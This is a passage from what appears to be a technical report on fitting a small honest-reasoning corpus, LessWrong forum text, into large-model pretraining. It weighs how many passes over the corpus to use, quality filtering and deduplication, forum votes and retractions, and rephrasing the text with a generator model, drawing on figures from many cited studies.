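Adding the music late worked better for the middle-sized set of 30 million tokens. They took a model trained on 180 billion general tokens and trained it on another 20 billion, with 1% drawn from the music set. This gave about 6.7 passes over the set and beat every share they had tried from the start. One of those shares, 0.1% of 200 billion tokens, also gave 6.7 passes, so the late start seems to have helped in some way other than reducing repetition. With only 3 million tokens of music, the late stage gave 67 passes and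 the model still overfitted.

This is some evidence for putting a small honest-reasoning corpus into midtraining, where a few passes are enough to give it a 1% share. A developer could also split the passes between the main run and midtraining, but these experiments didn't test that.

### A wider filter or more passes

A corpus builder can also reduce the number of passes by accepting more text. Sedova and colleagues studied this trade-off by scoring English web pages with an automatic quality classifier. They treated the pages in a chosen band of scores as the scarce source, mixed them with unfiltered web text, and trained models of about 100 million parameters on the mixture. They tested the models on the text used to train the classifier to recognize good writing.

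The top 1% of pages came to 26 million tokens. Even when these pages made up only 10% of the mixture, the lowest share tested, the model began overfitting on them about a tenth of the way through the run, after roughly 12 passes. After 30 billion tokens of training, the best loss with the top 1% was 2.80, while a wider band, from the 90th to the 99th percentile, reached 2.33. The wider band included none of the top 1%, so its advantage came from the additional text and not from repeating the best pages less often.

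A control experiment confirmed that the classifier's scores were meaningful. When Sedova and colleagues cut all the filtered sets to about the same size, so that each had about the same number of passes, the stricter filter always won. The advantage of the wider band therefore depends on how scarce the text is:

| Size of the top 1% | Band with the lowest loss |
|---|---|
| 26 million tokens | 95th–99th percentile up to about 5 billion training tokens, then 90th–99th |
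| 132 million tokens | 95th–99th percentile up to about 14 billion training tokens, then 90th–99th |
| 264 million tokens | 95th–99th percentile throughout the 30-billion-token run |

LessWrong's curated posts hold between 1 million and 4 million tokens, fewer than the smallest band here. If the result carries over, a corpus of only curated posts would saturate early in a long run, and the rest of the forum would be worth including despite its lower average quality. But a classifier's score only roughly approximates the judgement of a forum's editors. If the curated posts contain most of the forum's careful reasoning, including other posts could add tokens without adding much more of that reasoning.

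### Damage to the rest of the model

Repetition looks much more harmful in other experiments. Hernandez, Brown and colleagues found in *Scaling Laws and Interpretability of Learning from Repeated Data* (2022) that repeating a small fraction of the training data at the wrong frequency could severely degrade a model. It disproportionately damaged induction heads, which continue patterns from earlier in the text. They trained every model on the same number of tokens, so the small models had far more text per parameter than the large ones, which made the damage hard to compare across sizes.

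Chudnovsky, Kazdan and colleagues (2026), in *Internal Data Repetition Destroys Language Models*, repeated the experiment but trained larger models for longer. Their models had 34 million to 344 million parameters. In every run with repetition, 90% of the tokens were fresh educational web text and 10% came from a smaller set of documents of the same kind. They varied how many times each document in that set appeared while keeping its share at 10%, so more repetitions meant a smaller set. They measured loss on other text from the same source.

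The damage was greatest at an intermediate number of repeats, about 1,400 passes over 50,000 tokens for the 34-million-parameter model and about 155 passes over 4.5 million tokens for the 344-million-parameter model. The highest loss in each series was 1.0% to 4.2% above that of a run without repetition, but even small differences in loss take a lot of computing power to close. At its worst repeat count, the largest model did no better than a run without repeats that used 67% as much computing power.

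The repeated tokens made up a tenth of the run, so if they had simply taught the model nothing, the loss would have been about a tenth rather than a third. Repetition must also have interfered with what the model learned from the fresh text.

Chudnovsky and colleagues reproduced the same peak in linear regression with duplicated examples, which suggests that the effect isn't specific to language models. A large set repeated a few times gives no single document much weight, and a tiny set repeated thousands of times takes little of the model's capacity to memorise. A set between these extremes has enough influence to distort the model but is too large to memorise without using much of its capacity.

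These results are consistent with Apple's once loss on the scarce text is distinguished from loss on general text. Sedova and colleagues measured loss on the scarce text. They had no more German to add, so the alternative to repeating it was to train on less German. Chudnovsky and colleagues measured loss on general text, and their repeated documents replaced fresh documents of the same kind, so repetition could only hurt. The number of passes also differed, since 155 is far more than the 15 to 20 that worked best for German.

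A developer who adds forum posts cares about both losses. Baek and colleagues found that their 300-million-token sets raised the general loss only a little during pretraining, even at a 5% share and 33 passes. Sedova and colleagues found that general performance was worse at higher shares. They chose each model for its German loss, and a larger German corpus supported a larger share of the mixture. When the German corpus grew from 50 million to a billion tokens, the 101-million-parameter model's average score on English tests fell from 43.7% to 39.7%. Much of that drop probably came from training on less English.

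*InfoLaw*, another study of mixtures with repeated text, reports that giving high-quality text more weight can make a model worse when that text is limited, especially if the model trains for much longer than its size requires.

The main protection against harm from repeating a corpus as small as LessWrong is its small share of the training mixture. Twenty passes would fill about 0.03% of a 15-trillion-token run, compared with 10% for the repeated data in the damage experiments. If the harm shrank in proportion, a loss of a third of the computing power would become a loss of less than a thousandth. Nobody has tested whether it does, and the most harmful number of passes falls quickly as models grow. In the fitted trend, that number is nearly inversely proportional to the number of parameters, which would put it at about 6 passes for a model with 10 billion parameters. For 100 billion, the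 trend gives less than one pass, which is meaningless, and Chudnovsky and colleagues warn against using it for exact predictions at that scale.

### Why small trial runs mislead

Developers usually choose a mixture by testing several on short runs and using the best one for the full run. With a small corpus, this method can choose a bad mixture, because the same share repeats the corpus more times in the full run than in the short ones. Zhou, Alazraki and colleagues (2026) measured the resulting error in *Repetition Mismatch*.

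One experiment mixed WikiText, a set of 117 million tokens from well-rated Wikipedia articles, with general web text and judged each model by its loss on held-out WikiText. For a 1.17-billion-parameter model trained on only 234 million tokens, the best mixture was 100% WikiText, which makes sense because that is only two passes. In the full run of 3.74 billion tokens, the same mixture would mean 32 passes, and the best share was 15%, so the short run overestimated it by 85 percentage points.

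The remedy is to shrink the corpus along with the run. For a trial one-sixteenth as long, the developer keeps one-sixteenth of the documents:

passes = share × (D/16) / (U/16) = share × D / U

The sixteenths cancel, so every share gives the same number of passes in the trial as in the full run. With this correction, the best share in the short trial was 5%, 10 percentage points from the true optimum instead of 85. The developers of MiniMax-01, a large model released in 2025, had already used the procedure, but Zhou and colleagues isolated repetition as the cause of the error. Similar results with abstracts from PubMed, a biomedical database, suggest that the finding isn't specific to Wikipedia.

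The method has a lower limit on model size. For a model with 30 million parameters, the corrected trial was wrong by 55 points, compared with 25 for the uncorrected one. Small models need many passes even over the full corpus, and a sixteenth of it left them with too little text to learn from.

The full runs also help to explain why researchers report such different numbers of passes:

| Parameters | Training tokens per parameter | Best share of WikiText | Passes |
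|---|---|---|---|
| 30 million | 125 | 75% | 24 |
| 124 million | 30 | 35% | 11 |
| 345 million | 11 | 20% | 6 |
| 757 million | 5 | 15% | 5 |
| 1.17 billion | 3 | 15% | 5 |

The two largest models did best with about five passes, a quarter of Apple's figure, but their training was very short. Apple's German models had about 100 training tokens per parameter, and the only model here with a comparable ratio did best with 24 passes. Model size changes along with the ratio in this table, so the table can't separate their effects. Apple's finding that longer runs support more passes suggests that the ratio explains a good part of the difference.

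For LessWrong, an uncorrected trial would be misleading in the same way. A 1% share means 735 passes in a 15-trillion-token run but only 46 in a trial one-sixteenth as long. The corrected trial would use about 13 million tokens of the forum. It would still take a lot of compute, because Zhou and colleagues shortened the run without shrinking the model, so a developer would have to train the full-sized model on nearly a trillion tokens for each share tested. They also compared shares in steps of five percentage points, which is far too coarse for a corpus that should make up only a small fraction of 1% of the mixture.

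### A pass count for LessWrong

The table gives a worked estimate for LessWrong's 204 million tokens in a run of 15 trillion. It uses the first line of Apple's law with k set to 15, a round figure close to the 15.4 from single-source training. The right value of k for forum text is unknown.

| Passes | Tokens used | Share of the run | Worth, in fresh copies of the corpus |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.8 billion | 0.005% | 3.7 |
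| 10 | 2 billion | 0.014% | 7.8 |
| 20 | 4.1 billion | 0.027% | 11.8 |
| 40 | 8.2 billion | 0.054% | 14.9 |
| 735 | 150 billion | 1% | 16 |

Twenty passes give nearly three-quarters of the maximum benefit of repetition. Going from 20 to 735 passes would displace another 146 billion tokens of generic text but add only the equivalent of about four more copies of LessWrong, or less than a billion fresh tokens. Even this estimate is optimistic, because the experimental models began to get worse at far fewer than 735 passes.

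Repetition alone therefore can't raise LessWrong to 1% of a large training run. At 20 passes, that share would require 7.5 billion unique tokens, more than the generous estimate of 5 billion for all honest-reasoning text in English.

The estimate of 20 passes also comes from experiments on models much smaller than those it would be applied to. The largest model had 805 million parameters in Apple's experiments and 3 billion in DatologyAI's, and none of the runs described here used more than a few hundred billion tokens. A 100-billion-parameter model would be over a hundred times the size of Apple's largest. *Capacity-Aware Mixture Law Enables Efficient LLM Data Optimization* reports that existing mixture laws extrapolate poorly to large models.

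It isn't clear whether the estimate is too high or too low. Longer training supports more passes, and a 100-billion-parameter model trained on 15 trillion tokens would have 150 tokens per parameter, somewhat more than Apple's German models had. But larger models memorise more easily, and LessWrong would supply only 0.002 unique tokens per parameter. The closest match among the experiments is DatologyAI's smallest music set, with 0.003, and the model overfitted on that set even when the set came late in training. Those runs made at least 67 passes, so they don't show whether 20 would have been safe. A cautious developer might start with 5 to 10 passes and go higher only if the loss on held-out forum posts keeps falling and the loss on general text doesn't rise.

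## Choosing between more text and more passes over the best text

If a small corpus can be used for only about 20 passes, a developer has to choose between many passes over the best posts and fewer passes over a larger collection of more uneven quality. In experiments on web text, training on the best documents mostly worked better, even when the model saw them up to ten times. But in those experiments the tested text made up the whole training run, while a forum would make up a few hundredths of a percent of one. The case for keeping most of the forum is stronger in a run that large.

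### Ten passes over the best tenth

*Datasets, Documents, and Repetitions* (Fang, Pouransari and colleagues, 2025) compared RefinedWeb, a collection of English web text, with DCLM-baseline, the tenth of RefinedWeb that an automatic classifier scored highest. At several levels of computing power, models trained for ten passes over DCLM-baseline text beat models trained for one pass over ten times as much RefinedWeb text.

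The result required a change to the training recipe. With the usual weight decay, the setting that discourages memorising, heavy repetition did much more damage. These are average scores on 22 tasks for a model with 12.6 billion parameters, trained on 252 billion tokens of DCLM-baseline text:

| Passes | Usual weight decay | Doubled | Tripled |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.550 | 0.547 | 0.546 |
| 2 | 0.541 | 0.546 | 0.545 |
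| 5 | 0.532 | 0.539 | 0.528 |
| 10 | 0.489 | 0.523 | 0.513 |

At ten passes, doubling the weight decay undid more than half of the harm from repetition. Fang and colleagues suggest raising weight decay in proportion to the square root of the number of passes, which would mean roughly tripling it for ten passes. Doubling worked better here, so the rule is only a rough guide.

Higher quality didn't slow the decline in returns from repetition, which was much the same on DCLM-baseline, RefinedWeb and an older web collection called C4. The filtered text did better because each token was worth more to begin with, but enough repetition can erase that advantage. When the model had too few unique tokens for its size, repeating DCLM-baseline did worse than a single pass over RefinedWeb. Honest-reasoning text is very scarce, and Fang and colleagues expect that when text is much scarcer than computing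 power, a couple of passes over the larger set will beat many passes over the smaller one.

Aynetdinov, Haller and Akbik (2026), in *Repetition over Diversity*, ran a similar comparison in German, which has far less web text than English. They scored about 500 million pages for coherence, factual content and educational value, and 24.5 million pages, or 28 billion tokens, passed all three filters. A 350-million-parameter model trained for 3.6 passes over these pages averaged 39.2% on six tests, against 34.4% for a model trained once on 100 billion tokens of random German pages. The filtered text still did better when they doubled the training, to 7.2 passes over the filtered pages. A billion-parameter model gained slightly more from the filtered text than the smaller one did, but it had 28 unique tokens per parameter, and LessWrong would provide only 0.2.

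The choice of filter mattered a great deal. A model trained for 4.8 passes on a 21-billion-token German set that another team had filtered scored only 33.1%, worse than one trained on random pages. Aynetdinov and colleagues blame the weaker models that team used to judge quality.

Their own filters also helped most on tests of what the filters selected for. Training on the filtered pages raised the score on easy science questions from 41.1% to 50.6%. The score for predicting the last word of a passage was 37.6%, slightly below the score from pages chosen for coherence alone. Neither team filtered or tested for honest reasoning, so their results support repeating well-chosen text in general but don't show which forum posts to choose.

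### A separate count for each document

A developer can also repeat better documents more often than worse ones. Fang and colleagues tried this with 7-billion-parameter models trained on 138 billion tokens. They removed duplicates, ranked the documents by quality and used the ranking to decide how many copies of each to include.

The best pattern depended on how much text was available. With a pool of 3.8 trillion tokens, training on one copy of each of the best documents scored 46.1, and training on four copies of a more select group scored 44.6. A second pool had so few distinct documents that repeating them all equally meant using about three copies of each. There, giving better documents more copies, up to five, scored 41.2, while equal copies and five copies of only the top documents each scored 40.4. The gain is small, but it favours varying the number of copies by quality when text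 is scarce.

Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025), in *Olmo 3*, describe the same idea in a full-scale model from the Allen Institute for AI. They first removed duplicates, which cut 38.7 billion web pages to 9.7 billion, so that any remaining repetition would be deliberate. They sorted the pages into 24 topics and divided each topic into 20 bands by quality score. For each topic, a curve then set the number of copies for every band:

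tokens from a topic = unique tokens × average copies across its bands

In one example, the curve drops the bottom 40% of pages and rises to seven copies of the top 5%. They set the maximum of seven by experiment. They also report that, when they chose 250 billion tokens from a trillion, extra copies of the top 5% worked better than one copy of everything in the top quarter.

Even so, the Olmo developers would probably not put a forum in the main run. They prefer to keep small, valuable sources for midtraining because such sources may have little effect at pretraining scale. Wikipedia and Wikibooks together hold about 18 times as many tokens as LessWrong, yet they supplied only 0.04% of the main mixture, which is less than one full pass over their text.

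Removing duplicates from a forum needs more care than removing them from web text. Ettinger and colleagues cut repeated passages of 500 bytes or more, roughly 80 words, while keeping at least one copy of each. Forum commenters often quote the passage they are answering, so the same procedure would delete some of the longer quotations and leave those replies without the text they answer.

### Posts that restate the same idea

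Software can find copied text fairly easily but has more trouble with posts that make the same point in other words. To a capable model, such posts may be partly repeats. *Scale Dependent Data Duplication* (Kazdan, Levi and colleagues, 2026) studied this through gradients. A text's gradient is the set of adjustments that training on it would make to the model's weights. If two texts have similar gradients, the second teaches the model little it didn't learn from the first.

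They took 1,000 educational web pages and altered each one in several ways, such as dropping words, changing the capitalization, or translating it into Chinese, French or German. In weak models, the gradients of a page and its altered version were often no more alike than those of two unrelated English pages. In more capable models, they were clearly more alike, so a translation acted more like a second copy.

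Kazdan and colleagues turn this into an estimate of how many independent documents a collection is worth:

effective documents = n / (1 + ρ × (n − 1)/K)

Here n is the number of documents, K is the number of distinct meanings among them, and ρ, between 0 and 1, is the similarity of the gradients of two documents with the same meaning. Suppose that LessWrong's 45,933 posts express 10,000 distinct ideas, a number chosen only for illustration. The posts are then worth about 31,000 independent posts for a weak model with ρ at 0.1, and about 14,000 for a stronger model with ρ at 0.5.

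To measure how much repetition raises loss, they trained models with 34 million to 344 million parameters on pools of 100,000 to 100 million documents, sampling at random so that documents repeated. A limited pool hardly affected the small models but raised loss increasingly as models grew. In the fitted law, the percentage increase in loss grows with computing power and is roughly proportional to 1/K, where K is the number of distinct documents, so halving K about doubles the increase.

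Kazdan and colleagues acknowledge a gap in the argument. Their models were too small to recognise restatements, so the training runs used exact copies as a worst case. They also didn't test rewording within one language, which is how forum authors restate ideas. Two LessWrong posts about the same idea usually differ in their examples, objections and confidence, so they should overlap less than a page and its translation.

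The risk is still plausible for a forum whose members keep explaining a shared set of ideas. Once a collection of web text passed about 10 million documents, pages that closely matched others in meaning became much more common than the trend in smaller collections predicted. LessWrong is far smaller, but it also covers a far narrower range of subjects. A corpus builder could group posts by meaning and include fewer copies of posts from crowded groups. For a large model, text from a community with different subjects, such as AskHistorians, may also add more than the same amount of text from a forum that discusses LessWrong's ideas.

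### Votes, curation and retractions

A forum already has some quality marks, which cost nothing to use. LessWrong's are:

| Mark | How many | What it mainly reflects |
|---|---|---|
| Score from votes | All posts and comments; 1,904 posts are below zero | How many readers saw the text and approved of it |
| Frontpage | 22,581 posts (49%) | Moderators' view that the subject is of general, lasting interest |
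| Curated | 738 posts (1.6%) | Staff's view of the best work |
| Retracted | 10,239 comments | The author's decision to withdraw the comment |

None of these measures honesty. A well-known author's confident essay on a popular subject can get hundreds of votes, while a careful post on an obscure question may get four. Scores also depend on how many people were reading the site in the year a post appeared. Ranking posts within their year and topic would remove some of this bias, much as the Olmo developers ranked web pages within topics.

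A low score isn't good evidence of bad reasoning either. Readers may have downvoted a post because they disliked its conclusion, and the replies to a bad post can include some of the forum's most careful corrections.

Retraction is the mark closest to honesty, but a builder could easily misuse it. A retracted comment contains the claim its author abandoned, and the reason, if given, may be in a later reply. Repeating only the retracted comments would amplify the mistakes, and deleting them would remove examples of people admitting error. The crawl stores the retraction separately from the text, so it is better to keep the whole thread and add a line after the comment saying that its author retracted it. The retracted comments total only about 1.4 million tokens, so this takes few resources.

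Fang and colleagues found a useful way to combine two imperfect signals. They ranked each web page by classifier score and by how many copies of it existed on the web, then used the worse of the two ranks, so a page had to do well on both. This method produced the 46.1 mentioned earlier, compared with 44.4 for choosing pages at random. Someone building a corpus from forum posts could do the same with votes and a classifier trained to recognise honest reasoning. A popular but careless post would then rank low, and so would a careful one that readers found useless. The builder would first have to check the classifier against human judgement.

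### Frontpage posts or the whole site

A developer could give all the passes to frontpage posts. If the 22,581 frontpage posts are of average length for the site, they contain about 39 million tokens, roughly a fifth of LessWrong. The table compares this with using all of LessWrong, and estimates the value of repeats with the same formula and constant (k = 15) as the earlier pass counts.

| Text | Passes | Training tokens | Worth, in fresh tokens |
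|---|---|---|---|
| Frontpage posts | 20 | 0.8 billion | 0.46 billion |
| Whole site | 4 | 0.8 billion | 0.76 billion |
| Whole site | 20 | 4.1 billion | 2.4 billion |

If there is room for only 0.8 billion tokens, frontpage posts are the better choice when each of their tokens is worth at least 1.7 times the site's average. With room for 20 passes over everything, that threshold rises to about five times the average, which is hard to believe because half of all posts are marked frontpage.

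Adding the rest of the site to a 15-trillion-token run would take another 3.3 billion tokens, or 0.02% of the run. The English and German experiments fixed the total amount of training, so every weak document took the place of a better one. In a large mixture, a weak forum post takes the place of generic web text, so the developer should drop it only if it is less useful than that text. Selection makes more sense in midtraining, where the token budget is much smaller.

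Selecting only posts would also discard the comments, which contain more than three-fifths of the site's words and most of the exchanges in which people object and concede. If frontpage posts attract at least half of the comments, keeping their threads would bring the selection to 100 million tokens or more. The extra text would probably help, since in Apple's experiments a wider quality band gave better results than a top band of 26 million tokens.

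### When to add a looser community

Each extra pass over LessWrong is worth less than the last, while text from another community starts with its first pass. Suppose that a new token from the other community is worth a fraction v of a new LessWrong token. The other community becomes the better choice after about

passes over LessWrong = 15 × ln(1/v)

If the looser text is 80% as useful as the best text, switching to it becomes worthwhile after about three passes over the best text. At 50% it takes about ten passes, and at 25% about 21. The formula leaves out overfitting, which would make the switch worthwhile sooner. When there is room for both, the looser text is worth adding whenever it is more useful than generic web text.

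The hard part is estimating v, which depends on what the developer wants the model to learn. Skeptics Stack Exchange has strict rules on evidence, so it might add something that LessWrong lacks. The EA Forum shares many of LessWrong's habits and ideas, so it is a safe addition, but a large model might learn less from it. ChangeMyView is riskier because its persuasive posts could teach a model to sound sure on weak evidence. If they do, v is negative for this purpose, and another pass over LessWrong is better even if it teaches almost nothing.

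A short trial could give a rough answer. Ettinger and colleagues usually test a source for midtraining by training a partly trained model on 10 billion more tokens, half from the source and half from the web, and comparing it with a model that gets only web text. A forum is too small to supply 5 billion tokens, but they also run versions with less of the source. A developer could give one model another pass over LessWrong and a second model the same number of tokens from ChangeMyView. The developer should then compare the two models on text from a third community, measuring both the average loss and the loss on words that express confidence.

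## Rephrasing the corpus with a language model

Training on a set of forum posts about 20 times gives most of the benefit of repetition. Rephrasing gives the model the same posts in new words, which makes them harder to memorise. The benefit is modest. In the experiment whose corpus was closest in size to LessWrong, 32 rewrites of every document helped about as much as adding new text half the size of the original corpus.

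### The procedure

A developer who wants to rephrase a corpus has six things to do:

1. Split long documents into pieces that the generator can rewrite without losing content.
2. Write a prompt that sets the style or format of the new version.
3. Choose a generator.
4. Sample several versions of each piece.
5. Filter out versions that are badly written or stray from the source.
6. Mix the rest with the original text.

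Much of this goes back to *Rephrasing the Web*, in which Maini, Seto and colleagues (2024) applied Web Rephrase Augmented Pre-training (WRAP) to ordinary web pages. They used Mistral-7B, an open-weight model with 7 billion parameters, to rewrite the pages in four styles: in language simple enough for a toddler, in the style of Wikipedia, in terse and difficult prose, and as questions and answers. They first split the pages into pieces of at most 300 tokens, because the model often lost information when it rewrote longer ones. They then mixed rewritten and original text in equal amounts so that the trained model could still handle typing errors and messy pages.

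A 1.3-billion-parameter model trained on this mixture averaged 49.4% on eight general tests, compared with 47.4% for one trained on the same web text without rewrites. Doubling the web text without adding rewrites gave 47.3%. About two-fifths of the gain came from TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model's answers are true. Of the eight tests, it comes closest to measuring honesty, but it doesn't measure whether the model's confidence matches its accuracy. The mixture made the model slightly worse at predicting the original kind of web text.

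Splitting is awkward for forum posts because the later pieces lose context. An average LessWrong post of about 1,700 tokens would make six pieces, and the generator would see the "epistemic status" at the top only with the first piece, although it applies to all six. Kimi Team's *Kimi K2* (2025), the report on Moonshot AI's trillion-parameter model, describes a partial solution in which the developers rewrite the pieces in order, give the generator the surrounding text as context, and join the results. A corpus builder could also attach the epistemic status to every piece of a post, and the parent post to every comment.

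Rephrasing has become common, but some developers avoid it. Microsoft (2026) reports that it pretrained its MAI-Thinking-1 model on 30 trillion tokens of human-generated data and chose not to use synthetic text.

### Thirty-two versions of every document

Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2026), in *Data-efficient pre-training by scaling synthetic megadocs*, started with 164,000 web pages averaging 1,243 tokens. The total, about 204 million tokens, is almost exactly as much text as LessWrong contains. They trained a model with 300 million parameters and did not limit computing power, so only text was scarce. Meta's Llama 3.1 8B Instruct rewrote each page as a Wikipedia article up to 32 times. The rewrites averaged 708 tokens, 43% shorter than the original pages.

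They fed this text to the model in two streams. The real stream contained only the original pages, while the synthetic stream contained all the rewrites and one copy of each original. Each training sequence of 4,096 tokens came from a single stream, and a mixing fraction set how many of the sequences were synthetic. The number of passes over the real stream then determined the length of the run:

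total training tokens = passes over the real stream × real tokens / (1 − mixing fraction)

With 32 rewrites per page, the best settings were 16 passes and a mixing fraction of 0.75. These settings give about 13 billion training tokens. Nearly 10 billion of them come from the synthetic stream, which the model went through about two and a half times.

The separate streams let the developer add rewrites without reducing the model's exposure to the originals. In a single shuffled pile with 32 rewrites per page, only one document in 33 would be an original. Keeping the originals matters because leaving them out lost about 70% of the improvement in a test with two rewrites per page.

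Repetition still helped when the corpus was rephrased. As the number of rewrites per page rose from two to 32, the best number of passes over the original pages rose from four to 16. The extra variety seems to have let the model train on the originals more times before overfitting.

The best run without rewrites, which already used a well-chosen number of passes, reached a loss of 3.55 on unseen web pages. With 32 rewrites the loss was 3.41, and it was levelling off. Kim and colleagues converted this into data efficiency, meaning how many times more real text a plain run would need to reach the same loss. They used a formula from earlier work:

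loss = 1.89 + 1.30/D^0.23

Here D is the amount of real text. Solving for D at each loss and taking the ratio gives

data efficiency = ((3.55 − 1.89)/(3.41 − 1.89))^(1/0.23) ≈ 1.47

The published figure, calculated from unrounded losses, is 1.48. Rephrasing removed only about 8% of the loss that more text could remove, but a run without rephrasing would need 48% more text to match it, because loss falls slowly as text is added.

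The return on the generated text is therefore low:

- new text: 32 × 164,000 × 708 ≈ 3.7 billion tokens
- value: 0.48 × 204 million ≈ 98 million tokens of real text

Each rewritten token was worth less than 3% of a real one. If the result held for LessWrong, the rewrites would still be worth about eight years of new posts and comments at the forum's average rate of growth.

### Joining the versions into one long document

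The same rewrites help more if the model sees them together. When Kim and colleagues joined all the versions of a page into one long document, with the original at the end, data efficiency rose to 1.64. Putting the original last worked slightly better than putting it first. They suspect this is because the rewrites contain less detail, so the model has to learn to fill in what is missing.

They got the best result, a data efficiency of 1.80, by adding text to the original pages instead of rewriting them. They cut each page into 33 equal pieces and inserted a rationale written by the generator at each of the 32 cuts. Each rationale is a short passage of background and reasoning that leads from the text before the cut to the text after it.

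| Method, with 32 generations per page | New tokens | Data efficiency | Worth in real text | Gain on three tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate rewrites | 3.7 billion | 1.48 | 98 million tokens | 5% |
| Rewrites joined together | 3.7 billion | 1.64 | 131 million tokens | 6% |
| Inserted rationales | 2.2 billion | 1.80 | 163 million tokens | 9% |

Part of the advantage came from longer training. The best settings for both kinds of long document were 32 passes over the real stream and a mixing fraction of 0.9. That comes to about 65 billion training tokens, five times as many as for separate rewrites. When Kim and colleagues used the settings that suited separate rewrites, the long documents still did better, but their advantage no longer grew with the number of generations.

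A small number of rewrites may be enough. With two rewrites per page, joined together, the loss was 3.456, which the same formula converts to a data efficiency of about 1.3. Two rewrites thus gave nearly half the gain of 32, from a sixteenth of the generated text.

Joining rewrites should suit a forum well, since each long document could end with the original thread, in its authors' own words. Rationales are riskier for honest-reasoning text. The generator writes the reasons with the author's later conclusion already in its input, so the model would learn from rationalisation. The author may have reached the conclusion some other way, or had only a hunch. Kim and colleagues also told the generator to use "concise, simple, and declarative language", which leaves little room to express doubt.

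The rationales would also be much longer than the forum's own text. At an average of 424 tokens each, 32 of them would make up almost nine-tenths of an expanded LessWrong post. Cutting an average comment into 33 pieces would leave about three words in each. Anyone trying the method should use far fewer cuts and leave short comments whole.

### From web pages to a forum

All of these gains were measured on general web text, with a small model that had no other real text to learn from. In a large pretraining run, generic text already delays overfitting on the forum posts, so rephrasing may add less.

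Larger models could gain more, though. When Kim and colleagues repeated the experiment with a 1.5-billion-parameter model, all three methods lowered the loss by at least 0.06 more than for the smaller model. This also weakens the concern that rephrasing works only by passing knowledge from a strong generator to a weak model, since the larger model had less to gain from this.

They also describe an earlier experiment with 1.3 million tokens of articles, about the size of LessWrong's curated posts. Repeating the articles raised an 8-billion-parameter model's accuracy on questions about them by up to 3.5%, while training on 840 million tokens of the model's own rewrites raised it by 16.6%. Rephrasing can evidently help a capable model absorb a tiny corpus, but the questions tested what the articles said, not whether the model had learned when their authors were justified in being confident.

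### New wording or more passes

Kimi Team compared rephrasing directly with repetition. They took a partly trained copy of Kimi K2, trained it further on Wikipedia text in three ways, and tested it on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions:

| Training text | Passes | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Original text | 10 | 23.76% |
| One rewrite of the text | 10 | 27.39% |
| Ten different rewrites | 1 | 28.94% |

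Training covered each article's content ten times in all three cases, so the difference comes from the wording. Ten different rewrites did best, but a single rewrite repeated ten times gave 70% of the gain. Most of the benefit therefore came from rewriting the text at all rather than from variety, perhaps because the generator stated the facts more clearly or in a form closer to the questions.

This comparison is limited evidence for rephrasing a forum. Clearer statements of fact help a model answer factual questions, but they don't necessarily make a forum post a better example of weighing evidence. The comparison also covers only one test and one model, and the table has no error margins.

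Kimi Team were more cautious in the full training run than in this experiment, and rephrased each large body of factual text at most twice. They call the wider use of synthetic text an open research problem because it is hard to extend to varied sources without introducing factual errors.

### Choosing a prompt

The prompt affects the result more than any other choice, according to Niklaus, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026), in *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?*. They trained 1.2-billion-parameter models on 21 billion tokens each, half of them original educational web pages and half rewrites of such pages, and averaged the scores on 12 tests. All the rewrites in this table came from a generator with a billion parameters:

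| Format of the rewritten half | Average score |
|---|---|
| Mathematical word problems with solutions | 15.31 |
| Tables, each with a question and answer | 14.83 |
| Varied questions and answers | 14.58 |
| Lists of frequently asked questions | 14.45 |
| Tutorials | 14.30 |
| Continuations in the style of the page | 13.73 |
| Guided rewrites in the author's voice | 13.72 |
| Wikipedia-style paraphrases | 13.14 |
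| None (original pages only) | 11.82 |

Every format here beat the original pages, but a stronger web collection, DCLM, scored 13.77 without rewriting. Small differences in score mean little, since changing a run's random starting point moved the score by 0.16 to 0.49.

The structured formats did best partly because they resemble the tests. With another generator, the table format raised the score on one reading test by 18.7 points over DCLM but lowered the score on HellaSwag, a common-sense test, from 9.25 to 7.66. Niklaus and colleagues warn against confusing better training text with text that happens to match a benchmark's format.

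For an honest-reasoning corpus, the bigger problem is that common prompts remove the person doing the reasoning. Maini and colleagues asked for "high-quality English language as in sentences on Wikipedia", and Kim's team used similar words. An encyclopedia article has no "I" who can be unsure or mistaken. Suppose a commenter writes, "I argued last month that this drug works, but the larger trial found nothing, so I was wrong." An encyclopedia version might read, "A larger trial found no effect." This version is accurate and would pass a check for factual errors, but it omits the admission of error. Rephrasing the comment as a table or a mathematical problem would preserve even less of it.

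The guided rewrite is a better starting point. It has the generator plan its changes and then write in the original author's voice. With the one-billion-parameter generator, it scored no worse than the Wikipedia style, and its score rose to 14.58 with a 4-billion-parameter generator. Keeping the author's voice doesn't seem to lower scores on ordinary tests.

Changing the format could even reduce the risk that the model reasons honestly only in text that looks like a forum post. If it is also trained on the same qualified claim in an answer to a customer, a letter and a laboratory report, it may be more likely to qualify its claims outside the forum. The prompt would have to tell the generator to preserve who believes the claim, how strongly and why. None of these studies tested such a prompt, and a generator may change the stated confidence even when told to preserve it.

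### Choosing a generator

Large generators have little advantage on the usual tests. When Niklaus and colleagues used the mathematical prompt, models trained on the rewrites scored 13.80 with a generator of 270 million parameters, 15.31 with one billion and 14.76 with 27 billion. The pattern was similar when they trained larger models, with up to 6.2 billion parameters, on the rewrites. In *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training*, Kang, Ardalani and colleagues (2025) also found that generators larger than about 8 billion parameters didn't necessarily produce better training text.

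The variety of a generator's output can matter more than how well it follows instructions. In a sample of 1,000 mathematical rewrites, Qwen 3 always produced both a problem and a solution, while SmolLM2 gave a complete solution only 68% of the time. Models trained on SmolLM2's rewrites still performed better. Niklaus and colleagues attribute Qwen 3's worse result to what they call template collapse, in which a generator keeps producing text with the same structure. In a larger sample, 7,619 of Qwen 3's 10,000 rewrites began with "Problem:", while SmolLM2's had 1,897 different openings.

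A forum builder could cause the same fault by telling the generator to begin every version with a confidence level. It would be better to leave statements of confidence where the original author put them.

A forum is so small that rewriting it takes little compute even with a large generator, whereas most of the interest in small generators comes from the compute needed to rewrite hundreds of billions of tokens. Niklaus and colleagues used a 1.7-billion-parameter generator to make FinePhrase, a dataset of 486 billion tokens, at about 33 million tokens per hour on each GPU. At that rate, 32 rewrites of LessWrong would take about 110 GPU-hours. Another dataset was made with a 70-billion-parameter generator at about 1.1 million tokens per hour. The same rewrites would then take roughly 3,400 GPU-hours, which is still tiny compared with a large training run. The builder can therefore choose the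 generator that best preserves the author's reasoning, even if a smaller one would do as well on benchmarks.

### How much rephrased text to mix in

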